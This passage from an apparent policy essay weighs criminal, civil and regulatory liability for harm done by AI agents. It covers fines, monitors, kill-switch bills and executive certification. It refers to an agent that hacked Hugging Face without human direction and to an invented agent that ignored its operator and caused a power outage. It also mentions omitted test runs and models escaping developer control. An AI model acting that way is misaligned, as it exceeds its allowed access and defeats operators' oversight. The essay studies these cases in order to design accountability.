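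After a crash, a permanent investigative body has legal powers to collect the evidence, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on OpenAI's agreement. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) calls for reporting modelled on aviation, with a fixed deadline and enough technical evidence for outsiders to reconstruct what an agent did, what permissions it had and which safeguards failed. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, also asked for more public information about incidents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Without such evidence, a prosecutor would struggle to use either of the designs that start from harm.

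The worst AI disaster could also cost more than the developer is worth. Boeing estimated the grounding of the 737 MAX at more than $18 billion and survived it. Suppose that an AI developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion:

Expected harm to everyone: $1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion

Most the owners can expect to lose: $100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million

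A $300 million precaution that removes the risk is well worth taking for society but not for the owners. Increasing the fine to $2 trillion would not change this, because the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. For risks of this size, the law has to apply before the disaster or put something other than the company's money at stake.

### What new laws and bills would change

By November 2026, several states had AI safety laws. Illinois had gone furthest on outside checks, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. But Tam notes that the main federal proposals had not become law.

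In October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill closest to the Hugging Face case. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable.

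This would remove the need to prove that a person intended the intrusion. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it knew they could, and the dispute would be about its safeguards. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, a low level of fault for an offence that Murphy says could send executives to prison. The bill would not cover the invented outage, since the agent had permission to operate the network and did not hack anything.

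Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has drafted a civil equivalent, the CLAIM Act. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would make developers liable for harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. A victim could then sue without showing what anyone at the company intended.

An offence of lying to a regulator requires an official decision, and other proposals would create such decisions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate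 negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

Lawmakers have found it easier to draft crimes about what chatbots say, because they can list forbidden content in advance. An American bill would punish companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves, according to Mollenkamp. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime, with prison sentences of up to five years, to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, such as material promoting terrorism. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the British government preferred to regulate chatbots under existing online safety law. It would be harder to draft a crime covering the actions of an agent with access to a power network, because a legislature cannot list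 everything the agent might do.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump can veto their bills and has opposed binding AI rules. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 seats for Democrats, so they would need at least four Republican votes.

### Prosecution, licensing or lawsuits

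Slabe's best argument for criminal liability is that a civil claim depends on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face, which relies on other AI companies, did not sue OpenAI and chose to work with it on repairing the damage. A prosecutor can bring a case even when suing would be against the victim's commercial interests. But civil law leaves a smaller gap than this suggests, because a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

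Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* supports prosecution because political appointees may regulate AI badly. It offers little hope for federal prosecutors either, but suggests that state prosecutors could act. They would need a suitable offence in state law and technical evidence that a regulator is better placed to collect.

Opponents think new liability would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes this case against two bills, one of which would let people sue when a developer's lack of reasonable care causes harm. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) warns of a "chilling effect" while America competes with China, and compares the Hawley proposal to blaming a carmaker when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison suits cases where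 a criminal misuses an AI model, but not the Hugging Face intrusion, which no human criminal was directing.

Supporters of licensing want the authorities to act before a disaster. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes preventive regulation for the most advanced systems only, arguing that many foreseeable misuses of AI are already illegal. Acting early also addresses disasters that no company could pay for, but only if the regulator can find the danger. In the invented case, an agency that read the developer's summary would have approved the agent. Licensing therefore needs a penalty for false reports and does not entirely replace criminal law.

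Audits could be voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, in return for protection from civil claims over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a reason to accept outside checks without waiting for a full regulator. But certifiers may compete for developers' business by being lenient, and a certificate is worth little if the auditor never sees the raw test results.

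Courts can use civil liability now, which is why Lawfare published a case for relying on it while there is no federal regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wants to go further. Its model state law, described in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that such harm could be too great for any victim or insurer to absorb. It could also exceed what the developer can pay, and most victims would then not be fully compensated even under strict liability.

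Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of civil claims may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The threat of criminal charges would add to that fear, so the case for either kind of liability depends partly on how the penalties apply to a company that looks for problems and reports them.

### Fines, monitors and limits on release

A fine scaled to turnover avoids the French problem of a maximum that Airbus can earn in under two minutes. But turnover is a poor measure of an AI developer that spends heavily before it sells much. Take a company with a turnover of €200 million and a research budget of €2 billion:

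3% of turnover: €6 million

3% of research spending: €60 million

The maximum fine in Europe would be €15 million in this case, because under the AI Act the maximum cannot be lower than that. A legislature could let the court base the fine on turnover or research spending, whichever is larger. Anthropic has suggested a similar test for federal rules, which would cover companies with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

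A monitor could be more useful than a fine if the fault lies in how a developer tests its models. The monitor would need access to raw results and enough expertise to understand them, and the Boeing dispute is a reason to let a court or regulator appoint the monitor. Florida's attorney general has proposed court-ordered monitoring for companies whose AI products are involved in crimes, along with fines, payments to victims and suspension of business in the state (CBS News, *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*; FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*). Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, registered outside evaluators would review developers regularly, whether or not a crime had occurred, and report any imminent serious risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

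Stopping a model is the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft. It protects the public directly, and a developer may fear losing months of sales more than a fine. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. According to Baker Botts, under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge and show that the model could foreseeably, and in the near future, do over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

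Involving a judge is a sensible safeguard against a political shutdown, but the threshold is high. After the hypothetical outage, the department might be unable to stop the agent unless many other networks also used it. Even then, it would have to show that ignoring an operator counts as escaping the developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping the power narrow. A lower threshold would be reasonable for a temporary halt while investigators examine the cause. At the other extreme, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break their ban, but closing a developer would not remove copies of a model it had already released for download.

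### Personal duties and credit for reporting

The owners' limited losses are a reason to make executives personally responsible for some safety decisions. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues for personal legal consequences when AI executives knowingly put the public at risk. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break their bill's bans and pauses. American law can punish executives even for violations they did not know about. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), which upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation had a defence.

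Long prison sentences would be hard to justify on that basis, because a chief executive cannot read every test record. A narrower duty would work better. The executive responsible for a release could be required to certify that the report includes every run and that someone outside the testing team has checked it. Knowingly signing a false certificate would be a crime. An executive who had not arranged the check could not honestly sign, so in the invented case the missing runs would probably have been found before the sale.

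A developer that finds such an omission later needs a reason to report it. Suppose that the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, but 0.5% if the developer reports the problem within 72 hours of finding it and suspends the affected model. With a turnover of €2 billion:

If it hides the problem: €60 million

If it reports and suspends: €10 million

The €50 million discount encourages disclosure only if concealment is likely to be discovered, so it depends on audits and protected whistleblowers. The 72 hours should start when the developer first has good reason to suspect a problem. Otherwise managers could delay the start by not looking at the test records, while the agent stayed connected to the network.
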